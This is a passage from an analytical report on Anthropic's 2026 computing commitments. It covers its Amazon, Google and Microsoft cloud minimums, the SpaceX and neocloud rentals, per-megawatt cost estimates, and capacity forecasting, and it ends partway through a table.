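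The signed agreements don't guarantee that the sites will be built. In the amended prospectus, Anthropic warns that some partners depend on outside financing, and that contracted capacity could arrive late, cost more or never arrive if that financing becomes unavailable. About $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments of all kinds can still be cancelled or depend on conditions such as financing, buildings or permits. Those conditions protect Anthropic from paying for capacity it doesn't get, but it would still lack that capacity.

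### Gas plants and long power contracts

Some of the planned facilities will have their own gas-fired power plants. This avoids the wait for a large grid connection, but each plant may have only one customer to pay for it. Anthropic has therefore accepted long contracts. Some of its dedicated power and data center arrangements have initial terms of 20 years, with prices that rise every year and payments due whether or not it uses the capacity.

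Anthropic also pays for the fuel, with no upper limit on the price. A gas plant typically burns about 8,000 British thermal units (Btu) of gas to produce a kilowatt-hour, so running 1 GW all year would take about 70 trillion Btu. Gas is priced per million Btu, and each extra dollar on that price would cost Anthropic about $70 million a year. An $8 rise would add about $560 million a year, which is a lot for electricity but less than a tenth of the yearly rent on 1 GW of chips.

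The length of the contracts is probably a greater risk than the price of gas. Anthropic can replace its chips or let a five-year lease on them expire, but it would still owe payments for the power plant. The plant's owner, in turn, risks Anthropic being unable to keep paying for 20 years. Global Data Center Hub points out that chips at least serve as collateral for the debt that bought them, and that owners can move them elsewhere. A gas plant beside an empty data center would be harder to reuse, especially without a strong grid connection.

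Anthropic has also guaranteed up to $500 million of a landlord's payments under a contract to buy power. The landlord is an American colocation provider, a company that rents out data center space, but Global Data Center Hub does not name it. It could be TeraWulf, but the match is poor because the collateral TeraWulf owes under its Kentucky power contract should come to far less than $500 million.

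### Is Hawesville part of Anthropic Direct?

No source appears to name Hawesville as part of Anthropic Direct, so including it is an inference, but the lease fits the description well. Cape Fear Advisors writes in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* that TeraWulf's filing on the lease shows Anthropic itself as the tenant. TeraWulf provides the power and the building, which Anthropic reserved more than a year before it would need most of the chips. Google guarantees the rent. Anthropic was discussing this arrangement for its own leases in June, less than a month before it signed.

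The 20-year term also matches that of some contracts in the prospectus. If the Hawesville lease is one of them, its rent probably rises every year, which would support the estimate that it starts near $730 million and rises about 2.7% a year.

The companies have not said publicly who will run the computers at Hawesville or which chips Anthropic will put there. Fluidstack could run the site, as it does elsewhere. The chips could be North Star's TPUs, since their deliveries begin in 2027 and the first halls are due late that year, but Anthropic could still choose other chips for the later halls.

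## What does Anthropic buy from Amazon, Google and Microsoft?

Anthropic Direct is still new, and Anthropic's three main cloud suppliers are Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Its contract with each one sets a minimum that Anthropic must pay even if it leaves the machines idle. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, gives the minimums from the prospectus as amended on 2 November:

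| | Amazon | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main chips | Trainium | TPUs | Nvidia GPUs |
| Announced capacity | Up to 5 GW | About 3.5 GW | Up to 1 GW |
| New capacity starts | First half of 2026 | 2027 | November 2026 |
| Minimum payment | $110.0 billion | $121.3 billion | $44.9 billion |
| Period of the minimum | May 2026 to April 2036 | April 2026 to July 2033 | November 2026 to June 2033 |
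| Average per year | $11.0 billion | $16.5 billion | $6.7 billion |

### Amazon

The Amazon agreement, announced in April 2026, is the longest of the three. Anthropic committed more than $100 billion over ten years and secured up to 5 GW of new capacity. The agreement covers Trainium2, Trainium3 and Trainium4 chips, with an option to buy later generations. Amazon says the agreement also includes tens of millions of cores of Graviton, its processor for ordinary computing.

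Anthropic needed some of this capacity quickly. It was already using more than a million Trainium2 chips, but a surge of new users had made Claude slower and less reliable at peak hours. Anthropic expected meaningful new capacity within three months and nearly 1 GW by the end of the year. Amazon will also add capacity in Asia and Europe to serve users there.

If Anthropic spends less than the $110.0 billion minimum, it must pay Amazon the difference, known as a true-up. For example, if it had bought only $90 billion of services by April 2036, it would owe another $20 billion. Anthropic can leave early only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract and fails to fix the problem, so a fall in demand for Claude would not release it.

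The deal matters to Amazon too. Anthropic's minimum equals about 19% of AWS's backlog of services ordered but not yet delivered, which was about $578 billion at the end of September.

### Google

On 6 April 2026, two weeks before the Amazon announcement, Anthropic announced an agreement with Google and Broadcom for several gigawatts of new TPU capacity, starting in 2027. The usual estimate is about 3.5 GW. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, called the agreement the company's largest computing commitment so far. Most of the capacity will be in the United States.

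Anthropic leases some of its TPUs from Broadcom, so it does not pay for all of them through its Google contract.

In May, news reports put Anthropic's spending on Google Cloud at $200 billion over five years. The 26 October version of the prospectus instead gave a minimum of about $114.5 billion through July 2033, according to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026). A week later, the amended version raised that minimum to $121.3 billion. Like the Amazon contract, the Google contract has a true-up.

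Anthropic has also committed to buy more TPU capacity from Google and other providers, for delivery between 2028 and 2031. It expects to pay $125 billion to $150 billion, depending on how much capacity arrives, the price, and whether certain conditions are met. With the Google minimum, the total is $246 billion to $271 billion. The $200 billion in the May reports could be an early version of the same commitments or cover only some of them. Zinner could not tell which from the prospectus.

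### Microsoft

In November 2025, Anthropic signed a deal with Microsoft to spend $30 billion on Azure. The announcement also provided for up to 1 GW of capacity using Nvidia chips. The commitment had grown to at least $47.2 billion in the final prospectus of 19 November 2026, according to Cape Fear Advisors.

The Microsoft contract is slightly easier to leave. Microsoft delivers the capacity in blocks, and Anthropic can cancel any block that has not arrived. That could be useful, because Microsoft told investors in late October that some of the GPU capacity it rents from other companies was running late. Cancelling would save Anthropic money, but Anthropic would have to find the computers elsewhere.

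### Why the dollars and gigawatts don't match

Dividing the announced dollars by the announced gigawatts gives a price that is far too low. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* puts the Amazon and Google deals together at about $300 billion and 11 GW, or about $2.7 million per MW a year over ten years. At Hawesville, Anthropic will pay $2.4 million per MW a year for the building alone.

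Cloud service also includes the chips, which cost at least $8 million per MW a year in Anthropic's leasing deals. The lower estimate for the full cost of Anthropic Direct is $11.2 million per MW a year. At that rate, running 11 GW for ten years would cost about $1.2 trillion, four times the announced amount.

Most of the gap probably arises because Amazon agreed to provide *up to* 5 GW, while Anthropic agreed to pay *at least* $110.0 billion. If Anthropic takes all 5 GW, it will probably pay much more than the minimum.

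The minimum would probably pay for much less computing. At about $11 million per MW a year, 1 GW would cost $110.0 billion over ten years. Anthropic expected to receive close to 1 GW from Amazon by the end of 2026, so the minimum may cover little more than that first gigawatt. If Trainium is much cheaper than leased TPUs, as Amazon's marketing suggests, the same money would buy more.

Part of the gap exists because Amazon will add capacity gradually and Anthropic will not have 5 GW for the whole ten years. If the supply rose steadily from zero to 5 GW, the average would be 2.5 GW and the minimum would be $4.4 million per MW a year, which is twice the figure for a constant 5 GW but still too low to pay for the chips.

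The contracts also have different lengths. The $200 billion reported for Google was over five years, or $40 billion a year. Adding Amazon's $10 billion a year would bring the total to $50 billion a year, or about $4.5 million per MW annually if all 11 GW were running. If the 11 GW includes TPUs that Anthropic leases from Broadcom, the $300 billion leaves out part of their cost.

The Microsoft deal has the same problem. Its latest minimum averages about $7.1 billion a year, or $7.1 million per MW if spread over 1 GW. Recent contracts for Nvidia capacity cost about $16 million per MW a year, and at that price the minimum would pay for only about 440 MW.

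### Supplier, investor, seller and competitor

All three companies sell Claude to their customers. Amazon offers it through a service called Bedrock, Google through Vertex AI and Microsoft through Foundry. More than 100,000 customers use Claude on Bedrock. A company that already uses AWS can add Claude to its existing account and bill, which makes the sale easier for Anthropic and gives the customer another reason to stay with Amazon. The cloud companies also use Claude themselves.

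These companies also compete with Anthropic. Google develops its own leading models, Gemini. Quartz (2026) reported that Amazon committed $50 billion to OpenAI about two months before it expanded its deal with Anthropic. Amazon stands to gain from its shares whether OpenAI or Anthropic wins more customers.

All three are also investors in Anthropic. Amazon had invested $8 billion before 2026 and added $5 billion in April, with up to $20 billion more to follow. By October, up to $15 billion of that remained, according to the prospectus. Amazon provides the money $5 billion at a time as Anthropic reaches targets for computing capacity under their commercial contracts, so more becomes available as Anthropic's bills from Amazon grow.

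Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic shares under an agreement signed in March 2026 and another $10 billion when Anthropic listed on the stock market in November. Reports in the spring said that Alphabet, Google's parent company, would invest up to $40 billion in total. That matches the first $10 billion plus the $30 billion that Rijo found tied to revenue targets in Anthropic's contracts. But Zinner puts the later funding at up to $20 billion, available until December 2030. The November purchase reduces the later funding by up to $10 billion, which would leave $20 billion by Rijo's figure and $10 billion by Zinner's.

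Google can delay its funding if Anthropic's revenue over the previous 12 months is below target. Anthropic says it has exceeded the targets in the past. But if customers started to leave, Anthropic could lose access to the funding just when it needed help making its minimum payments to Google.

Microsoft's investment is smaller. According to Allmind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, Microsoft promised up to $5 billion alongside the November 2025 agreement and provided part of it in February 2026. It also bought $1 billion of shares at the listing, though these may count towards the $5 billion. Nvidia, whose chips Microsoft supplies, promised up to $10 billion alongside the same agreement and bought $10 billion of shares in November 2026. Anthropic completed both the public offering and the private sale to these companies on 20 November (Anthropic, 2026).

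Because Amazon invested early, its claim on Anthropic is worth much more than the money it put in. Some of that early money was in convertible notes, which are loans that turn into a fixed number of shares. Amazon still held $6.2 billion of them before the listing, convertible at about $3.37 a share. At the listing price of $83, those shares would be worth about $152.8 billion.

After the listing, Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic and Google 13.4%. Amazon would own 23.6% if it could convert all its notes, but its agreement caps its ownership at 12%. Since Amazon already owns 14.6% of the shares outstanding, the cap presumably applies to a broader count that includes shares Anthropic hasn't issued yet. Google has a similar cap of 14.99%.

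These stakes give the companies little formal control. Strategic partners mostly hold Class N shares, which normally have no votes, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Suppliers have more influence through their contracts, because they decide when to deliver capacity and whether Anthropic has met the conditions for more money. Google also guarantees the rent at several campuses, including Hawesville.

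### Are the deals circular?

Forlini calls these relationships circular. A cloud company invests in Anthropic, which commits to buying the company's services, and that commitment adds to the company's backlog. If investors then value Anthropic more highly, the cloud company also reports a gain on its stake, and Anthropic can raise more money to spend on computing. The concern is that all these figures could rise without any increase in what ordinary customers pay for AI.

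An investor's gains on its Anthropic holding can be larger than its sales to Anthropic. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Amazon valued its holding at $238.7 billion at the end of September, more than twice what Anthropic must pay Amazon over ten years. At the listing price, Amazon's shares and remaining notes would be worth about $289 billion. A 10% change in Anthropic's share price would then change the value of Amazon's holding by about $29 billion, which is more than Anthropic's minimum payments to Amazon for two and a half years.

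Defenders of the deals reply that real customers want the computing. The Substack writer saanyaojha argues in *Anthropic's Compute Speedrun* that Anthropic limits how much people can use Claude Code, its programming tool, because demand exceeds capacity. If the deals existed mainly to inflate the cloud companies' sales, Anthropic would have idle machines.

The size of the investments also supports the defenders. Under its April agreement, Amazon could invest up to $25 billion, 23% of the minimum it will receive from Anthropic. Google's reported maximum of $40 billion is 33% of its minimum, and Microsoft's $5 billion is about 11%. So even if Anthropic spent all this money with the company that provided it, at least two thirds of each minimum would have to come from elsewhere.

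So far, Anthropic's revenue from customers has covered its computing costs. In the third quarter of 2026, its revenue was $17.0 billion and its computing and infrastructure cost was $9.9 billion. After other expenses, it had an operating loss of $567 million (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). That loss is about 3% of revenue, which is small for a company said to depend on its suppliers' money, although some of the revenue comes from the cloud companies' own use of Claude.

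That reply is weaker for future payments. Computing costs rose about 77% from the previous quarter, while revenue rose 47%. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic has promised to pay Amazon until 2036, but many of its own customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay based on usage. Anthropic is trying to move these customers to multi-year contracts with minimum payments by offering lower prices.

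The financing of these deals is therefore partly circular, but customers currently pay for most of the computing. If demand stopped growing, Anthropic would need more money from investors to meet its minimums, and the critics' description would become more accurate.

If Anthropic collapsed, Amazon would lose a large customer and much of the value of its Anthropic shares. The lost sales alone would be manageable. Cape Fear Advisors calculate that Anthropic's average minimum yearly spending equals 1.5% of Amazon's revenue, 2.1% of Microsoft's and 4.1% of Alphabet's.

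### Why use three kinds of chips?

Anthropic uses Trainium, TPUs and Nvidia GPUs, so it can get more computing than any one supplier is likely to have available. It can also assign each job to the chips that suit it best, and keep Claude running if one supplier has an outage.

Using several kinds of chips also gives Anthropic more bargaining power. If Nvidia raises its prices, Anthropic can place its next order with Amazon or Google, and each supplier knows this when it makes an offer.

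Being a very large customer also lets Anthropic influence the design of future chips. Its engineers talk almost daily with Annapurna Labs, the Amazon unit that designs Trainium. The engineers report how the chips perform when training Claude, and Annapurna uses those reports to plan the next generation.

The disadvantage is extra engineering. Each chip family has its own software for turning a program into instructions and its own ways of moving data between chips. Code that runs fast on a GPU may run slowly on Trainium until engineers rewrite the parts that do most of the computation. Engineers must also check that Claude's answers are equally good on every chip, and repeat much of this work for new models and new chips.

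Anthropic built its own software to divide the work among the chips. The software also handles AMD chips, and Anthropic says in the prospectus that building it took "years of significant investment".

Anthropic is large enough to afford the extra work. If supporting Trainium took 300 engineers at $1 million a year each, it would cost $300 million a year, less than 3% of Anthropic's average minimum annual payment to Amazon. If Trainium were 5% cheaper than the alternatives, Anthropic would save about $550 million a year on that spending. A company that spends $100 million a year on computing would have to spend three times that amount on the same team.

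But the long contracts limit how freely Anthropic can switch. If TPUs became much better value than Trainium in 2030, Anthropic would still have to spend the contract minimum with Amazon until 2036. It could move only its spending above that minimum to TPUs, though it could also use Amazon's later chips if they had caught up.

The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures the main processors for all three chip families, so using all three doesn't protect Anthropic from a disruption in Taiwan. Anthropic lists its dependence on Taiwan as a risk in its prospectus. If an earthquake or a conflict stopped production there, Anthropic could keep using the chips it had, but Amazon, Google and Nvidia would all struggle to deliver new ones.

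## Why does Anthropic also rent from SpaceX and smaller cloud companies?

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic needed more chips within weeks, but most of the capacity in its large contracts was a year or more away. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, told a developer conference in May that the company had planned for tenfold growth but was growing at a rate of 80 times a year, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). The quickest way to get more chips was to rent machines another company already had running, and SpaceX was willing to rent out a whole data center.

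Anthropic also signed contracts in 2026 with the neoclouds CoreWeave, Lambda and Nscale. CoreWeave promised to deliver its first capacity that year. Lambda and Nscale will use buildings still under construction, so they cannot ease the shortage in 2026.

### The SpaceX agreements

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, owns xAI, which develops the Grok models and runs two very large data centers near Memphis, Tennessee. On 6 May 2026, Anthropic announced that it would take all the capacity of the older one, Colossus 1, giving it more than 300 MW and 220,000 Nvidia GPUs within the month. xAI kept the newer Colossus 2 for its own work. Anthropic also told SpaceX it was interested in developing several gigawatts of computing in orbit, according to Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026), but it did not place an order.

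SpaceX disclosed the price two weeks later, when it filed for its stock market listing. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a lower fee in May and June 2026 while the capacity was arriving, according to the passage quoted by Willison (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) put the total at nearly $45 billion. By then, the deal also included part of Colossus 2, where xAI was training Grok 5. SpaceX's final prospectus of 12 June listed about 325,000 GPUs across the two sites, according to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

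After the first three months, either company could end the agreements with 90 days' notice. Musk wrote on X that SpaceX, not Anthropic, had asked for the short term.

The deal then grew much larger. In late September, 龙's *Anthropic与SpaceX算力协议规模曝光* relayed a Reuters report that Anthropic's confidential draft prospectus put the deal's maximum at $84.5 billion. The version published on 26 October put it at $120.5 billion. Payments would be about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expected in December. If the June price per GPU still applies, $3.1 billion a month would pay for about 800,000 GPUs.

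The agreements may also last longer than planned in June. The October prospectus says only that they extend into 2029. Cape Fear Advisors calculate that Anthropic's spending would reach $120.5 billion between late July and early December 2029, so either the end date has moved past May 2029 or Anthropic will spend less than the maximum.

### Renting from a competitor

SpaceX competes with Anthropic through Grok and Cursor, a programming tool it agreed to buy in 2026, so it could want the chips back for its own products. SpaceX told the Securities and Exchange Commission in June that if the agreements ended, it could easily rent the capacity to others or use it for its own models. Google and the startup Reflection AI already rent from SpaceX.

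The October terms give Anthropic some protection because neither company can give notice before January 2027 under one agreement or March 2027 under the other. The earliest possible exits are therefore in early April and at the end of May. Once notice is allowed, Anthropic could have only three months to replace the machines. It usually arranges capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so a sudden exit by SpaceX could leave a gap of 9 to 15 months unless other suppliers had spare capacity.

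SpaceX would also lose a lot of money by leaving the deal. In the third quarter of 2026, an unnamed "Customer B", which Bloomberg later identified as Anthropic, provided 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue, or about $5.03 billion. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) puts SpaceX's AI revenue that quarter at $7.6 billion, so Anthropic probably supplied about two thirds of it. At the full rate, Anthropic will pay $9.3 billion a quarter, which would be about half of SpaceX's total revenue if its other revenue stayed level.

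SpaceX is therefore unlikely to leave the deal while it has chips to spare. The risk would rise if Grok became popular enough to need them, if xAI wanted them for a large training run, or if another customer offered a higher price. SpaceX could also use the threat of leaving to ask Anthropic to pay more.

Anthropic has the same right to leave. If it gave notice under both agreements as early as possible, it would owe $12 billion to $19 billion from December 2026 until it had left both, or at most 16% of the $120.5 billion maximum. The exact amount depends on how the monthly fee is split between them.

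This freedom is valuable because much of Anthropic's other capacity is due in 2027. Anthropic can keep the SpaceX machines if new sites open late and drop them if the sites open on time. At Hawesville, by contrast, it owes rent for 20 years. But one month of the SpaceX machines at the full rate costs more than three years of Hawesville's average rent.

### CoreWeave, Lambda and Nscale

| | CoreWeave | Lambda | Nscale |
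|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 10 April 2026 | 31 August 2026 | 26 August 2026 |
| Place | United States | Nueces County, Texas | Mason County, West Virginia |
| Chips | Several Nvidia models | Nvidia Vera Rubin | Nvidia Vera Rubin |
| Size | Not announced | About 350 MW | About 460 MW |
| Term | Several years | Six years | Six years |
| Value | Not announced | $35 billion | Up to $44.6 billion |

CoreWeave said its first capacity for Anthropic would come online later in 2026. Its announcement mentions both developing and deploying Claude, so Anthropic probably plans to train models there as well as serve users, according to SiliconANGLE's *CoreWeave inks multiyear cloud deal with Anthropic* (2026). CoreWeave's shares rose 11% on the day of the announcement.

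The Lambda deal is less certain, because neither company had announced it when The Next Web relayed the first reports in *Anthropic has signed a $35bn cloud deal with Nvidia-backed Lambda* (2026). That article didn't say how long the deal would last, but Enterprise DNA (2026) cites Bloomberg for a six-year term.

Hut 8 is putting up the building in Texas. Nvidia will lease it for 15 years and buy the chips, and Lambda will install them and sell the computing to Anthropic, according to Entrepreneur India's *Anthropic Signs USD 35 Bn Computing Deal with Nvidia* (2026). If Anthropic leaves after six years, Nvidia will still have about nine years of rent to pay. Nvidia is taking that risk so that Anthropic, which also buys from Google and Amazon, will use its chips.

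The campus is probably Beacon Point. Hut 8 had not named the tenant there, but the Financial Times identified it as Nvidia, according to Pulse 2.0's *Anthropic Reportedly Signs $35 Billion Lambda Cloud Deal*. Anthropic would then be using Hut 8 buildings in both Texas and Louisiana without being Hut 8's tenant in either state.

Nscale, a London company, has disclosed more because it is preparing to list its shares in New York. In its September filing, it valued its agreements with Anthropic at up to $44.6 billion and said that no one had committed to finance the project (Rijo, 2026, *Nscale loses $1.02bn in six months*). Nscale lost $1.02 billion in the first half of 2026 on revenue of $140.6 million. The Anthropic contract would bring in an average of $7.4 billion a year, about 26 times Nscale's annualized first-half revenue.

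Nscale will need a lot of money to earn that income. 460 MW would cost about $20 billion at Epoch AI's typical cost of $44 billion per gigawatt, or $23 billion to $28 billion by Nvidia's estimate. Nscale already had $5.5 billion of debt (Dina, 2026, *Nscale’s IPO filing shows $5.5bn of debt*). Nvidia has helped it so far as a shareholder, chip supplier and lender, and also supports about $860 million of Nscale's lease obligations.

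The schedule is also tight. OODA Loop's *Anthropic and Nscale strike $45 billion cloud deal* reports that two people told CNBC Anthropic's machines should come online at the end of 2027. But Nscale expects the campus's first 2 GW of power in the first half of 2028, according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia-Backed Nscale Touts $103 Billion Contract Book Ahead of IPO*. Unless some of that power arrives earlier, the machines won't be able to start on schedule.

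Anthropic can end the contract if Nscale misses certain milestones or fails to keep enough computing available, according to 李 in *AI数据中心“新贵”Nscale IPO*. Ending it would save Anthropic money, but the company would have to find 460 MW elsewhere at short notice, perhaps at SpaceX's prices.

The Next Web (2026) relays a Semafor report that two richer companies had already turned this capacity down, Microsoft while reviewing its data centers and Google after examining its spending. Those reasons suggest that Anthropic was more willing than either company to wait for an unfinished campus from a young supplier, and they don't point to a fault in the site.

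Anthropic also signed smaller deals. Channel Insider's *Anthropic Inks $45B Cloud Computing Deal With Nscale Ahead of IPO* lists a $10 billion contract with Volta for a data center in Norway and a $5 billion server deal with AMD. In September, 龙 reported a $13.7 billion agreement with Rum Group, a company with ties to President Trump. The same month, 李 reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had begun competing for data centers of 20 to 30 MW, less than a tenth the size of Hawesville.

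### What the higher price pays for

The Lambda and Nscale contracts together come to $79.6 billion over six years for about 810 MW. That is $16.4 million per MW a year, nearly seven times Hawesville's average rent of $2.4 million. Lambda charges $16.7 million and Nscale charges $16.2 million. Lambda's figure depends on the reported six-year term, and a five-year contract would raise it to $20 million.

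Most of the gap exists because the neoclouds supply the chips. Chips and networking cost $7.2 million per MW a year at Epoch AI's hardware cost of $30 billion per gigawatt and 24 cents a year per dollar spent. They cost about $10.4 million at the price of Anthropic's October deal for TPUs.

Nscale's forecasts give a rough idea of what it would spend on staff, repairs and overheads. It has told investors it could have annual revenue of about $18.1 billion and adjusted earnings of about $13.6 billion. If those earnings are before interest, tax and depreciation, running costs would be about a quarter of revenue, or $4 million per MW on the Anthropic contract. Subtracting $2.4 million for rent and $0.6 million for electricity leaves about $1 million for staff, repairs and overheads. That amount would be higher if Nscale owns most of its buildings instead of renting them.

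| Part of the price | Estimate per MW a year |
|---|---|
| Building | $2.4 million |
| Chips and networking | $7.2 million to $10.4 million |
| Electricity | $0.6 million |
| Staff, repairs and overheads | About $1 million |
| Remainder | $2.0 million to $5.2 million |
| Total | $16.4 million |

On these estimates, chips account for between half and three quarters of the $14 million gap, and electricity and operation for about a tenth. The remaining 14% to 37% includes the supplier's profit and any extra interest that a young company has to pay. It may also include a higher price for Nvidia's chips, since the upper estimate comes from TPUs.

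Speed can explain little of the remainder, because Nscale's machines are due at the end of 2027, at about the same time as the first halls at Hawesville. For the extra money, Anthropic gets a supplier that raises the capital and runs the machines, and it commits for six years instead of 20.

SpaceX's price is a better measure of what Anthropic pays for speed. As of June, Anthropic was to pay $15 billion a year for about 325,000 GPUs, or about $5.30 per GPU an hour. Colossus 1 has about 1.4 kilowatts of capacity per GPU. If the other GPUs needed the same amount, the total would be about 440 MW and the price about $34 million per MW a year. But Colossus 2 includes Nvidia's newer GB200s, according to HotHardware's *Anthropic Inks Massive SpaceX Compute Deal Ahead of $2 Trillion IPO*, and these probably use more power. At 2 kilowatts each for the 105,000 GPUs beyond Colossus 1, the price would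 be about $29 million per MW a year.

Anthropic therefore pays SpaceX roughly twice as much per MW as it will pay Lambda and Nscale. The difference per unit of computing is probably larger, because Lambda and Nscale will use Vera Rubin chips, which are newer and should do more work with the same power. Some of the extra $13 million to $18 million pays for the right to leave at 90 days' notice, since SpaceX could lose its largest customer. The rest pays for having machines in 2026 rather than late 2027.

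### The effect on third-quarter results

Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term computing in the third quarter of 2026, about half its total computing and infrastructure cost. Customer B paid SpaceX almost the same amount that quarter, $5.03 billion, so nearly all the short-term computing probably came from SpaceX, although Anthropic did not name the supplier when it gave the figure.

The cost helped turn an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter into an operating loss of $567 million. Rijo quotes the prospectus as amended on 2 November, which attributes this mainly to the short-term computing and a $2.0 billion charge for matching donations. The charge used no cash, and without it Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

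Spending on computing and infrastructure rose from 48% to 58% of Anthropic's revenue, according to Makhana Mornings' *Anthropic results put compute contracts in focus* (2026). If the share had stayed at 48%, Anthropic would have spent about $1.7 billion less, slightly more than the fall in its operating result. If machines rented short-term cost twice as much as comparable long-term capacity, as the SpaceX estimate suggests, the premium was about $2.5 billion.

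Anthropic would not have saved that much by doing without the machines, because it would have had to turn customers away. Even with half its computing money going to expensive short-term capacity, it took in about $1.70 of revenue per dollar spent on computing, compared with about $2.06 in the second quarter.

The bill will be larger in 2027. At $3.1 billion a month, SpaceX alone would cost $9.3 billion a quarter, nearly as much as all of Anthropic's computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic cannot use its exit rights to reduce that bill before April unless SpaceX agrees to new terms.

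## How much computing does Anthropic need, and how does it decide?

Anthropic has to order computing capacity a year or more ahead, yet its sales doubled about every two months in early 2026. It will probably have 4.5 to 5 GW running at the end of 2026, and its signed contracts would bring the total to about 16 GW.

### Revenue growth

The clearest sign of demand is run-rate revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. When Anthropic (2026) announced its TPU agreement with Google and Broadcom in April, it put the figure at more than $30 billion, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025. The figure had passed $47 billion by late May, when Anthropic (2026) announced a funding round. Ehsan (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* that the latest figure, from the version of the prospectus Anthropic filed on 10 November, is about $81 billion.

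| Date | Run-rate revenue | Compared with end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | About $9 billion | |
| 6 April 2026 | More than $30 billion | 3.3 times |
| May 2026 | More than $47 billion | 5.2 times |
| 30 September 2026 | About $71 billion (Ehsan's calculation) | 7.9 times |
| 31 October 2026 | About $81 billion | 9 times |

Run-rate revenue grew fastest early in the year. It rose fivefold by mid-May, then 50% over the next four and a half months, or about 10% a month. In October it rose 14%.

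The October figure may be a little high. Anthropic multiplies the last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and adds 12 times its monthly subscription fees, so one busy month has a large effect. Actual third-quarter revenue multiplied by four is $67.8 billion. Anthropic also warns investors that growth will slow, possibly sharply.

In other ways, revenue understates demand. It leaves out customers Anthropic lacked the capacity to serve, and it falls when prices do. According to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026), price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Without them, revenue would have grown 52% instead of 47%.

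It is unclear whether a shortage of computing caused the summer slowdown. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, mainly blames the models, saying that users disliked several Claude Opus releases and that OpenAI's Astra was impressive. Anthropic also had more computing to sell in the third quarter, when it spent $4.3 billion more on computing than in the second. But perhaps $2.5 billion of that increase was the premium for short-term rentals. The rest would have bought about a third more computing at ordinary prices. Revenue grew by more than that, so capacity could still have been tight.

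### Limits and outages

A company selling shares has a reason to say, as Anthropic does in its prospectus, that customers want more than it can supply. But users had felt the shortage months earlier:

- **13 to 28 March:** Anthropic doubled usage limits outside the busiest weekday hours, according to Anthropic's *Claude March 2026 usage promotion* (2026). The offer encouraged people to work when machines were free.
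- **26 March:** Anthropic tightened session limits at peak hours. An employee, Thariq Shihipar, estimated that about 7% of users would hit limits they had not hit before, according to The Letter Two's *Anthropic’s Demand Problem Is a Good Problem* (2026).
- **2 April:** Paying customers were facing usage limits and outages because server capacity had not kept up with demand, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026).
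- **20 April:** Anthropic acknowledged that consumer growth had hurt Claude's reliability and performance.
- **6 May:** Anthropic doubled the five-hour limits on Claude Code for paying users and removed the peak-hour cuts for Pro and Max subscribers.

The May change is the best evidence that capacity was the cause. Anthropic raised usage limits on the day it announced the SpaceX deal, and its *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* attributes the increase to that deal and other recent ones.

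Anyone ordering computers in early 2025 would have found some of the demand very hard to predict. The Letter Two lists Anthropic's dispute with the Department of Defense among the causes of the March surge.

### Serving customers and developing models

Research and training probably use more of Anthropic's computing than customers do. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) concludes that they took most of the company's computing budget in 2025. OpenAI divided its computing roughly evenly between these uses and customers that year.

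The split for 2026 is less certain. Kahn reports that in the first half of the year Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research. Those add up to $12.1 billion, but Global Data Center Hub puts total spending on computing and infrastructure at $8.9 billion. The $9.7 billion may be the whole research budget, including salaries. If the $2.4 billion is all computing, serving customers took about 27% of the $8.9 billion. The true share could be higher, because the cost of serving free users may be counted elsewhere.

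A rough check gives a similar answer. Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated in an August 2026 interview (*Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*) that Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million a year from each megawatt that serves customers. At that rate, the October run-rate would need about 1.6 GW, roughly a third of the capacity Anthropic should have by the end of the year.

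Customer demand determines how much computing Anthropic needs to serve its customers, but the company chooses how much to use for research, which could always use more. Dario Amodei argues that the benefit shrinks as research's share rises. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that raising that share from 50% to 70% of a company's computing would make a model only about 1.4 times larger, so the money might be better spent elsewhere.

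Research also gives Anthropic some slack. If customers want more computing than it expected, it can take machines from research, and if they want less, researchers can use the spare ones. But it can't take machines from research for long without falling behind on its next model.

### The forecasting problem

Anthropic usually orders computing 12 to 18 months in advance, and buildings even earlier. Sales that double every two months grow 64-fold in a year, while sales that grow 10% a month roughly triple. Anthropic has seen both rates in 2026, and an order sized for one would be disastrous at the other.

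A simplified example shows what each kind of mistake costs. Suppose a company pays $12 million a year per megawatt under long contracts and $30 million for short-term rentals, and earns $40 million from each megawatt its customers use. These figures are close to Dylan Patel's estimates and the SpaceX price. The example leaves out research and staff.

| Forecast | Ordered | Needed | Revenue | Computing cost | Left over |
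|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2,000 MW | 2,000 MW | $80 billion | $24 billion | $56 billion |
| Too low, turns customers away | 1,000 MW | 2,000 MW | $40 billion | $12 billion | $28 billion |
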